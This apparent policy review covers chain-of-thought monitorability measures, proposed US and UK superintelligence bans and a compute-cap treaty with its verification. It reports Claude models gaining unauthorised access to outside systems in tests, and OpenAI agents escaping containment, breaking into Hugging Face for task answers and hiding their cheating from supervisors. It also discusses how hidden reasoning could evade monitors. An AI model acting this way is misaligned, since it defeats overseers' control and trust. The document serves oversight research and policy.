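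If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, its NLS depth is still 8,600, because every path reaches a readable token after one pass through the layers. If it instead feeds its hidden state back 10,000 times, which takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic, the path runs through a million layers without reaching a readable token.

| How the 100-layer model works | Layers between readable tokens | Approximate NLS depth |
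|---|---|---|
| Writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning | 100 | 8,600 |
| Runs all its layers twice before each token | 200 | 17,200 |
| Takes 10,000 hidden steps | 1,000,000 | 86,000,000 |
| Takes 10,000 hidden steps and writes text alongside | 1,000,000 | 86,000,000 |

By comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no NLS depth above 17,000 among open-weight models with a written chain of thought. They expect ordinary growth in model size to double the depth every three or four years. At that pace, it would take about 40 to 50 years to get from the depth of the model in the first row to that of the model in the third.

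### What the measure ignores

An inspector could work out the figures in the table before training begins, because they depend on the architecture, the training method and how the developer intends to run the model, all of which the developer has to plan in advance. An inspector can test monitorability only on a finished model, after the developer has paid to train it.

NLS depth does not measure whether a model's text stays readable. It does not change if reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into gibberish, or if a developer trains the model to do several steps in a single pass through its layers instead of writing them out. Sheffield and colleagues left readability out deliberately, because nobody can predict before training how legible the text will be. They recommend using the measure alongside tests on the finished model.

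The depth measure also misses some hidden communication. If several latent reasoners start exchanging hidden states instead of writing to each other in English, the amount of computation that nobody can read may grow enormously while the depth barely changes. Sheffield and colleagues suggest a second measure, the largest amount of computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

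The measure can also raise false alarms. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a small balancing calculation many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds about 12,200 to its NLS depth. Each calculation takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learnt, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and would let a developer argue for an exception.

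### What developers disclose

Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They looked for five indicators:

- access for qualified outsiders to raw chains of thought and to relevant details of the architecture
- how easily a person can follow the text
- whether the text reflects the computation behind the answer
- how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses
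- how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone

They gave all three companies full marks on the last indicator and partial marks on the other four. They infer that full reporting is feasible because at least one company has reported on each indicator. That inference is generous, since no company has yet fully met their reporting criteria on four of the five. The companies also use different tests, mostly private ones, so outsiders cannot easily compare or reproduce the results.

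The first indicator matters most for a design restriction. Davies and Bearman added architecture to it because a model can keep writing a chain of thought while relying on it less. Companies have been more willing to share chains of thought than details of architecture. In a pilot study, several gave raw chains of thought to METR, an evaluation organisation. Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share architectural information with evaluators when that information is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it worries about leaks.

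Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies publish the approximate depths of their models as multiples of the depth of a known open-weight model. Outside evaluators would confirm the figures by interviewing staff, without needing to see the architecture. Staff could also tell the evaluators in confidence if a company's statements were false. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that the company never releases. Outsiders could then spot a new design while the company could still drop it with little loss. Companies would also publish their policies on such designs and on how they weigh performance against monitorability.

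### Evidence that hidden reasoning can still be monitored

All these proposals assume that hidden reasoning is harder to oversee. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested this assumption on small models with about a billion parameters. Some wrote out their reasoning, some reasoned in hidden states and some answered immediately. The researchers asked maths and common-sense questions with and without a hint that gave the correct answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, it had relied on the hint. A monitor had to detect this without seeing the model's answer from the version with no hint.

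The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small program that read no text and that the researchers trained to recognise reliance on the hint from the model's internal numbers as it produced the answer. On maths questions, monitors that read the written reasoning could match the probe, because an answer taken from the hint often did not follow from the steps. They had less evidence on common-sense questions, where many explanations fit the same answer. Overall, the type of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or hidden.

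This is good evidence that hidden reasoning does not always defeat oversight, and that auditors should want access to a model's internals whatever its design. It is weaker evidence about the systems that worry Korbak and colleagues. Ferreira and colleagues knew what behaviour they were looking for and had labelled examples to train the probe on, but an overseer has none for a plan that nobody has foreseen. Their models also used only a few hidden states, far fewer than the 10,000 steps in the worked example. On a new set of questions, monitoring held up for maths but got worse for common sense.

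Sheffield and colleagues also acknowledge that Google DeepMind researchers could often work out what the hidden states of their DiffusionGemma model encoded, but expect this to get harder as models grow. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, instead propose confining dangerous skills to separate parts of a model, so that a monitor could detect their use without relying on the text. If any of these methods worked as well as reading a chain of thought, the Frontier Model Forum's reason for preferring readable designs would no longer apply.

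### From disclosure to a checkable rule

Davies and Bearman accept that disclosure does not prevent decline. OpenAI published Astra's poor results, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway. A legislator who wanted more than disclosure could turn Redwood's reports into a limit. For instance, a law could forbid developers from training or running a highly capable general-purpose model whose NLS depth is more than five times that of a named open-weight model.

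If the named model had a depth of 8,600, the limit would be 43,000. The model in the table that takes 10,000 hidden steps would exceed that limit by a factor of 2,000, so inspectors could catch such a design even with a rough estimate. Looped transformers are harder to regulate, because a developer can add loops one at a time until the model is just under the limit. Whether such a model was legal would then depend on how disputes like the one over DeepSeek-V4-Pro were resolved.

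Staff interviews might be enough to check a voluntary report, but a company that risks a fine has more reason to hide the true figure. A regulator would probably want to see the architecture and training code, which raises the conflict between transparency and security that Harack and colleagues describe. The regulator would also have to check how the company runs the model, because in some architectures the number of loops can be changed after training.

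People outside the company could also get around the limit by retraining a permitted open-weight model after its release, at least if the model is small. The hidden reasoners that Ferreira and colleagues studied all began as Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary open-weight model, which researchers retrained to reason without text. So far this has produced small models that do school maths, not capable planners.

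A more serious objection is that such a limit would have allowed Astra, if Pachocki's figure is right. The limit would prevent a sudden move to latent reasoning but not the decline that OpenAI measured. A minimum score for monitorability would address that decline, but a developer would learn only after training whether its model had passed. A minimum score might also encourage developers to train the chain of thought to look clear and harmless, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum advises against such training, all else being equal.

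Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Shah and Dragan that combines the two approaches. A developer could depart from written reasoning, but only after showing that monitorability had not suffered. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the best access to the evidence. The proposal still needs an agreed test of monitorability, which does not yet exist.

### What a developer would give up

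Developers who complied would mainly give up efficiency. According to Fortune, looping can considerably reduce the computing power a model needs for each prompt, and many businesses complain about the price of the best models. Nobody knows how much computing power a fully latent design would save. Delaney and two colleagues asked an informal sample of technical AI safety researchers to guess. The median guess was a tenfold gain in efficiency by the time developers reach AGI, though the guesses varied hugely. One of the three colleagues guessed that latent reasoning would probably prevail if the gain were more than about threefold.

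Ferreira and colleagues' results with small models suggest that developers would currently lose little or no accuracy by not building models that reason in hidden states. On maths questions without hints, the model that wrote out its reasoning got 62% right, against about 56% for the hidden reasoners. On common-sense questions the hidden reasoners did slightly better, scoring 64% to 66% against 63%. They also had the advantage of needing far fewer steps. These results are weak evidence of what hidden reasoning could do in a frontier model, where a developer could spend far more on improving it.

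A company would also lose some secrecy, since competitors could learn something about its design from even a single published figure for depth. It would have to give up research that might have made latent reasoning safe to use, unless the rule exempted small experiments.

Companies would probably accept a restriction most readily now, before any of them has a product that depends on latent reasoning. But Delaney and colleagues also see a danger in an agreement that lasts only a few years. If it collapsed once developers had much more computing power, they could all apply that power to the forbidden designs at once. Capabilities might then jump just as overseers lost the ability to read how the models reason.

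## The American and British bills to ban superintelligence and its precursors

Two bills introduced in September 2026 would make building some AI systems a crime. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in the United States Congress, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament. Neither is law. Both also cover precursors, which are capabilities, resources or kinds of research that the drafters regard as steps towards superintelligence, because a ban that began only once a superintelligence existed might come too late to enforce.

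### What the American bill would forbid

The American bill treats a system as superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, one covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the other covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

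In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their plan, the sponsors Sanders and Casar included systems that only match people across a broad range of domains, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers only to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains.

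Even the narrower wording leaves a court with a lot to decide. Suppose a regulator lists ten domains, and a model beats the average adult in nine of them but the best human expert in only three. The model is a superintelligence if "human performance" means the average adult's, but not if it means the best expert's. The regulator could also change the result by counting mathematics as four domains instead of one.

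The bill would also pause work on advanced AI systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. Stan reports that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and its approval before deploying a system.

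The ban on precursors is the bill's most far-reaching provision. Del Schlangen reports in the magazine Reason that the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed any one of them, and would count use inside a company as deployment. The first characteristic is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the capacity to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) includes the ability to subvert shutdown commands among the capabilities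 the sponsors wanted to prohibit.

The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American criminal law usually treats people as reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk without good reason. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), certain company decision-makers, and individuals who don't belong to a company, could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could lose its assets and its authorisation to operate. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk, means forcing a company to dissolve.

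None of the six traits depends on how a system compares with the most capable models. A hobbyist who knowingly kept an open-weight model that was good at hacking would possess a forbidden system, even if the best models were far better at it.

### One current model family against the six traits

Claude, the family of models made by the American company Anthropic, is a useful test case because several incidents and estimates in the debate concern it.

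| Trait | Evidence about Claude | Does Claude have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as in 2024–25, mostly because of AI use in research | Very probably |
| Hacking into computers | Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests | Yes |
| Deceiving humans | Claude can write a convincing lie for a character in a novel, and could send the same words to a real person | Yes, on a literal reading |
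| Helping to design weapons | In 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out dangerous help | Possibly |
| Modifying its own functions | An agent can rewrite its instructions and the software around it, but needs access to its weights to retrain itself | Depends on what "functions" means |
| Subverting shutdown commands | An agent would need enough access to the computers that run it | Unclear |

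The evidence on hacking is the firmest. MeriTalk reports that the models reached the internet from test environments run by another company. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner rather than a deliberate escape. The cause matters for judging how Claude behaves, but the trait in the bill is an ability, which the models plainly had.

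METR's estimate, which Schlangen cites, covers only well-specified tasks. Lawyers could argue over whether doubling the pace of improvement "greatly" accelerates research. But Schlangen points out that "greatly" does not qualify "automate", and that the sponsors have said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI.

Since one trait is enough for a ban, Claude would be illegal on a literal reading, and so would any rival with similar hacking skills. Tom's Guide is right that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, but the ones still allowed would mostly be weak. The bill might also ban some weak systems, such as Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, because it bluffs well, even though it can only play poker.

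The sponsors may not intend this. They want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could keep a model after making it safer. But removing the ability to hack from a model that programs well is difficult, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. An inspector would then have to confirm that the skill was gone.

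### What the British bill would forbid

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* for Parliament. The bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to British security because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective certain human authorities: the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition does not compare machines with human intelligence.

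Anyone who intentionally or recklessly developed such a system could go to prison for life. A court could fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The court would also have to order the weights, code and hardware involved to be destroyed, unless investigators needed them.

The draft treats precursors in different ways. Computing power for AI would remain legal, but the home secretary would register the main suppliers. Suppliers would have to record who used their capacity, how much and, where known, for what purpose. Automated AI research would be illegal, punishable by up to life imprisonment.

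Four skills fall between these extremes: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. They count only if a system can use them without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them, such as filtering training data and making sure training did not reward them. They would also have to look for harmless skills that might carry over into the dangerous ones.

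A developer who set out to materially improve one of these skills would commit the main offence of developing superintelligence. If the improvement was accidental, the court would presume that the work had created a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had ignored the risk, or had continued when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped.

The American bill would forbid having a dangerous trait, whereas the British draft mostly forbids making the trait stronger. A Claude model could therefore stay on sale in Britain with its present hacking skills, unless it already met the definition of superintelligence. A successor that was noticeably better at hacking could violate the ban. The home secretary could also order a developer to stop using a model for up to six months at a time if one of the model's skills was nearing a dangerous level,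 even if nobody had broken the law.

Because the draft focuses on improvement, it could apply even to weak systems. A small firm that took its model from poor to mediocre at hacking would have materially improved that skill, even if the model were still years behind the frontier. The draft softens this by requiring that precautions be only as burdensome as the risk warrants, but that would not help a firm that had set out to improve the skill.

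Inspectors could enter business premises, demand records and test a model themselves. They could also forbid the developer from watching or recording the tests, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass them. But Cohen and colleagues warn that a capable enough model might still recognise that it is being tested.

The offences apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain. They could cover Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but not a company that works entirely abroad.

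### How the two definitions go wrong

One imaginary system answers written questions better than any expert in medicine, law, mathematics and most other subjects, but has no goals and no access to anything except the screen. A second imaginary system is adaptive malware that can shut down police and army communications but cannot write a sentence.

The American definition based on human performance covers the question-answerer, which exceeds people in most domains, but not the malicious software, which exceeds them in only one. Building the question-answerer would therefore be a crime, even though Bengio and colleagues propose something similar as a safe alternative to agents. The malicious software would meet the other American definition only if it could destroy or disempower humanity, which the sponsors say includes overthrowing the federal government.

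The British definition, by contrast, covers the malicious software, which few people would call a superintelligence, and probably excludes the question-answerer until somebody turns it into an agent. That may take only a short program, as with the online shop's predictor.

The definitions also differ in what a regulator could prove before a model does harm. Examiners can test a model against the American definition before its release by giving it exams in law and mathematics and comparing its scores with people's. The British definition concerns whether a model would defeat the armed forces, which nobody can safely test by letting it try. This is closer to what the drafters fear, but prosecutors might not have convincing evidence until after the damage, so in practice the British draft depends on its precursor rules.

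Rules that rely on such proxies can fail to restrict what they are meant to restrict, even when everyone understands them. The American ban on assault weapons, which ran from 1994 to 2004, covered semi-automatic rifles with a detachable magazine and at least two features from a list that included bayonet mounts and flash suppressors. Those features had little to do with how fast a rifle fired, so manufacturers removed them and went on selling much the same rifles.

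The threshold of 10^25 operations is a better proxy, because compute does affect what a model can do. But Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, already counts as advanced under it. A newer and more capable model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would not be covered by the pause, and algorithmic progress will make such models more common. The precursor traits would still apply to it, but a regulator would have to test for them.

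Hacking is also a better proxy than a bayonet mount, because a system would need it to escape human control, so developers could not avoid the rule with a cosmetic change. But the rule would also take away a skill that defenders use every day. ControlAI's bill leaves the thresholds to regulations that ministers can update, and would make the home secretary publish the reasons for each precaution and review them at least every six months. This should help the rule keep up with the technology, though it also lets a minister decide much of what counts as a serious crime.

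### A ban on recursive self-improvement alone

In November 2026 Casar suggested a much shorter bill that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. Schlangen reports that Casar called such a "skinny bill" an important priority for the next Congress and thought it might win some Republican votes.

A narrower ban would avoid several of the problems above. It would not cover poker programs, and nobody would have to decide whether a model exceeded people in most domains. It would also target the process most likely to take a system from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

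The short bill would still need to define "recursive self-improvement". When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, but by Schlangen's count that bill uses the phrase only once and doesn't define it. The closest it comes is the trait of automating or greatly accelerating AI research, which today's best models very probably have. If the short bill copied that wording, it would be almost as broad as the long one.

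The British draft instead restricts an activity, the use of AI systems with "material autonomy" to carry out a substantial part of AI research. A system has this autonomy if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A company could therefore keep using a model capable of automating research, as long as people made the main decisions.

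Inspectors could look for evidence of this in project records and interviews with staff. But a company might stay within the law by having a manager approve everything without properly reviewing it. ControlAI's draft addresses this problem for the four precursor skills by disregarding human involvement that is only "nominal or perfunctory". The clause on automated research lacks those words, although the temptation to approve everything would probably be strongest there.

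### The arguments for and against

The sponsors argue that superintelligence has to be banned before anyone builds it, because nobody could undo the harm later. A regulator can recall a faulty car after an accident, but could not count on recalling a system that could overpower the government. The same reasoning supports rules on precursors, which might give the regulator time to act while people can still switch the system off.

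The incidents of July 2026 make this less speculative. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a task. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, so a rule about how people use AI would have been poorly suited to this case.

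*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now rather than wait for another such warning. Sanders' office says the major companies have promised to stop if their technology becomes too dangerous, and in September it complained that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Some of the companies' own staff agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and does not want companies to gamble on it.

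Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, whether or not it had done any harm. A locksmith could break into most houses, but is punished only for actually doing so. Governments do ban possession of some things because of what they could do, such as nerve agents, but those have hardly any peaceful use. Millions of people use products with the traits in the bill for ordinary work.

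This is a strong objection to the precursor list but a much weaker one to the ban on superintelligence itself. Someone who accepted it fully could still support banning systems able to overthrow a government, with a shorter and more exact list of warning signs. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' concern, seems close to this position. Roll Call reports that its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

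The objection about foreign competition applies to every version. President Trump describes AI as a race with China that the first country to reach superintelligence will win. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the ban might change only who built the system. In *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (WYSO, 2026), Casar replied that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so American rules and export controls would slow both countries down. That is plausible for developers who mainly copy, but the delay would last only until they could advance without American models. Casar also said that nobody can win a race whose finishing line is at the edge of a cliff. Both bills would require their governments to seek an international ban.

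### Challenges in American courts

An American ban would also have to survive lawsuits from companies that could afford very good lawyers. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts have extended it to computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The case concerned a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on a website.

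The government can still regulate protected code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Courts accept such a rule if it serves an important public interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. They would probably apply this more lenient test to a ban on training or running a superintelligence. The case for protecting model weights is also weaker than the case for protecting source code, since people do not read weights to learn each other's ideas.

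Rules on research are more open to free-speech challenges. If the government used the ban on "developing" a system to stop a scientist from publishing a paper on training methods, it would be restricting speech because of its content, and would need a compelling reason and a very narrow rule. The trait of deceiving humans could raise similar problems, because it concerns what a system can say to people. ControlAI's definition of manipulation makes an exception for opinions and other conduct that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression.

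Companies could also argue that the bill is too vague. The Constitution requires a criminal law to give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges could not apply it predictably. A ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence is open to the same objection. The list of six traits weakens this objection by giving developers something more definite to check, but words such as "greatly accelerate" might still be too vague.

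The new department would face further challenges whenever it filled in the bill's details. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so judges would decide for themselves what it means to exceed human performance in most domains. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before making decisions of great economic and political importance. The bill would give clear permission to ban superintelligence, but the department would have a weaker legal case if it extended the ban to a popular product that Congress had not plainly described.

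The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had made its rules, so a president could prolong it indefinitely by failing to appoint people. A court could order a slow agency to act, but the case might take years.

### Prospects

Tom's Guide reported that the American bill was still in committee after its introduction in September. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Casar cites a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70% of Americans supported an immediate ban and about 25% opposed it. But Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If he vetoed the bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both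 houses to override him.

The British bill is a private member's bill, introduced by an MP who is not a minister. Such bills rarely become law unless the government gives them time and support. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, but he has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Sobel's bill is therefore more likely to influence that debate than to pass in its present form.

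### What the European Union already bans

The European Union has prohibited some AI practices since February 2025. Its AI Act forbids, among other things, AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm, scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, and building facial-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. It also bans most systems that infer the emotions of employees or pupils. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

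A ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026. It also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

These rules apply when a company puts a system on the market or into service, or when somebody uses it. The Act largely excludes research and testing before that point. Most of the prohibitions therefore restrict products and uses rather than designs, and a laboratory could train an image model without breaking them.

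This makes enforcement much easier. A company that sells a nudification app has to advertise it, so an inspector can find it in an app store, upload a test picture and look at the result. The inspector does not need the weights or the training code, and does not have to predict what the app may be able to do after another year of research. The authorities can then order the company to withdraw it. Enforcement is harder when someone runs an open-weight image model at home, because there is no seller to fine and no app store to search.

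To be safe, a ban on superintelligence would have to apply before a product launch. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still undergoing internal tests, and a company could use a far more capable system for months without selling it. The American sponsors cover internal deployment for this reason, and both bills also cover development. Their inspectors would have to judge unfinished systems inside companies, using tests that might not reveal what the systems can do.

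## A draft treaty that caps training and restricts research, and how it would be verified

Inspectors would enforce a limit on training compute by counting the arithmetic used to train a system, so they would not have to judge what an unfinished system can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for such a limit, a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group that has warned for years that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. They admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty, and they offer their numbers as guesses for negotiators to improve.

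### What the draft would limit

The United States and China would lead the treaty's members. At first, they would be the only members of its executive council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would organise inspections and propose changes to the limits.

The central rule forbids training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A lower cap of 10^23 FLOP covers post-training, which is further training of a model after its first, general training. The lower cap also applies to any new training of models that existed before the treaty. Many of those models already exceed the main cap and are free to download, so the draft treaty is meant to prevent people from substantially improving them, not from running them.

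A developer would need permission to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The technical body would examine the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

These limits are low. The main cap is a tenth of the 10^25 operations at which Sanders and Casar's bill would count a system as advanced, and a thousandth of Aguirre's starting cap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by the middle of 2025. People could keep using all of these models, but nobody could train a new general model on that scale while the treaty lasted, which might be decades.

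The treaty would also cover chips. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 H100s, in one place or linked together for one job, would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors could enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have to register. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction.

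The technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, even above the main cap. These exemptions would keep many of AI's benefits, but officials would have to make judgements that a compute cap otherwise avoids. Before approving a very large medical model, for example, they would have to predict whether it would learn only medicine.

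### Why it counts computation instead of naming designs

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to cap training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. Anyone can work out the compute in advance if they know how many chips a developer will use, how fast the chips are and how long they will run. A rival government can make a rough estimate from outside, since training takes chips and electricity, but it cannot see whether a model plans for the long term or reasons in hidden states.

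The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence, so no one has to prove what a developer was trying to build.

Compute is still an imperfect proxy for danger, and the list of approved methods partly makes up for this. Its main purpose is to expose illegal research, because a developer with an unfamiliar algorithm would have to explain where it came from. Officials could also use the list to restrict designs, for instance by leaving out architectures that reason in hidden states.

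### A cluster just under the registration size

A cluster of exactly 16 H100s would not have to register. How long would it need to reach the main cap?

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Scher and colleagues assume that the owner uses 8-bit numbers and gets half the chips' top speed, which brings the useful rate back to about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. The rest is simple arithmetic:

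- 16 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second
- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

The same cluster would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, in about a week. The post-training cap is less secure than the main one, because a group with a downloaded model could use this cluster to reach 10^23 FLOP and break the cap in 73 days, on chips it never had to declare.

Scher and colleagues make the same calculation for other sizes and estimate how long the authorities would take, once the treaty began, to register each kind of cluster.

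| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

In most rows, the authorities would find a cluster at about the time it could first reach the main cap. The schedule is weakest for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. A hidden cluster of 50 H100s could reach the cap in about eight months, but the authorities might not find it until the second year. The treaty's text is stricter and gives countries 120 days to register everything, which looks unrealistic compared with the schedule.

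The calculation also assumes that each small cluster works alone. Ten working together without losing efficiency would need 73 days instead of two years. The draft therefore counts chips that share a job as one cluster, limits the memory of unregistered clusters and restricts research on distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites.

### Finding the chips

Verification starts with an inventory of the relevant chips, nearly all of which come from a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine TSMC needs to make them. Authorities could therefore begin with sales records, and Barnett and colleagues saw no technical obstacle to this in 2025.

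Large sites are also hard to hide. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

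Smuggled chips are a serious gap in the inventory. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a hundred sites of 1,000 chips, each able to reach the training cap in 12 days.

Chips could in principle report their own location, but Barnett and colleagues found that this too lacked a working prototype. A software update might add the feature to some existing chips, though an owner trying to evade detection would not install it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) wants governments to require that new chips work only if they can prove their location. This would not help with chips already sold.

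### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are being used for, because the draft allows data centres to run existing models, such as chatbots, but not to train their successors.

When developers train a large model, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, whereas a finished model can run on a few chips that exchange little data with the rest. Inspectors could therefore fit slow cables between small groups of chips. Finished models would still run, but large-scale training would become impractical. Inspectors could also monitor power use and network traffic to detect training. Cloud companies already sell tools that detect secret cryptocurrency mining in similar ways.

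Barnett and colleagues judged controls of this kind, along with cameras and resident inspectors, to be technically ready. But a measure that satisfies a company's own government may not satisfy a foreign government, which has to consider that the company and its government might be cheating together. Slow cables may also become less effective, because AI companies keep publishing ways to train models with much less communication between sites.

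If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This needs no new technology, but the country would also lose any permitted work the chips were doing.

### Confirming that only approved work runs

Suppose a university has permission to use 10^23 FLOP to train a model that translates legal documents. Inspectors must confirm that it is training this model and not another. They could read all the code and data, but the documents may be confidential, and a company in the same position would fear that inspectors might copy its methods.

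Harack and colleagues propose a way to check the work without showing it to anyone. It relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It does not reveal the file, but it will no longer match if somebody changes the file later. The check would go roughly like this:

1. While the university trains its model, trusted hardware produces commitments for the code, the data and the results.
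2. The university sends the files in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments.
4. The same computers test whether the files follow the rules, for example by repeating part of the training.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. Harack and colleagues propose, as an alternative, putting new devices in the network equipment around the chips. They think engineers might build and install these devices after as little as several months of focused work. Adding new features to the chips themselves would take years, and a suspicious government could not examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

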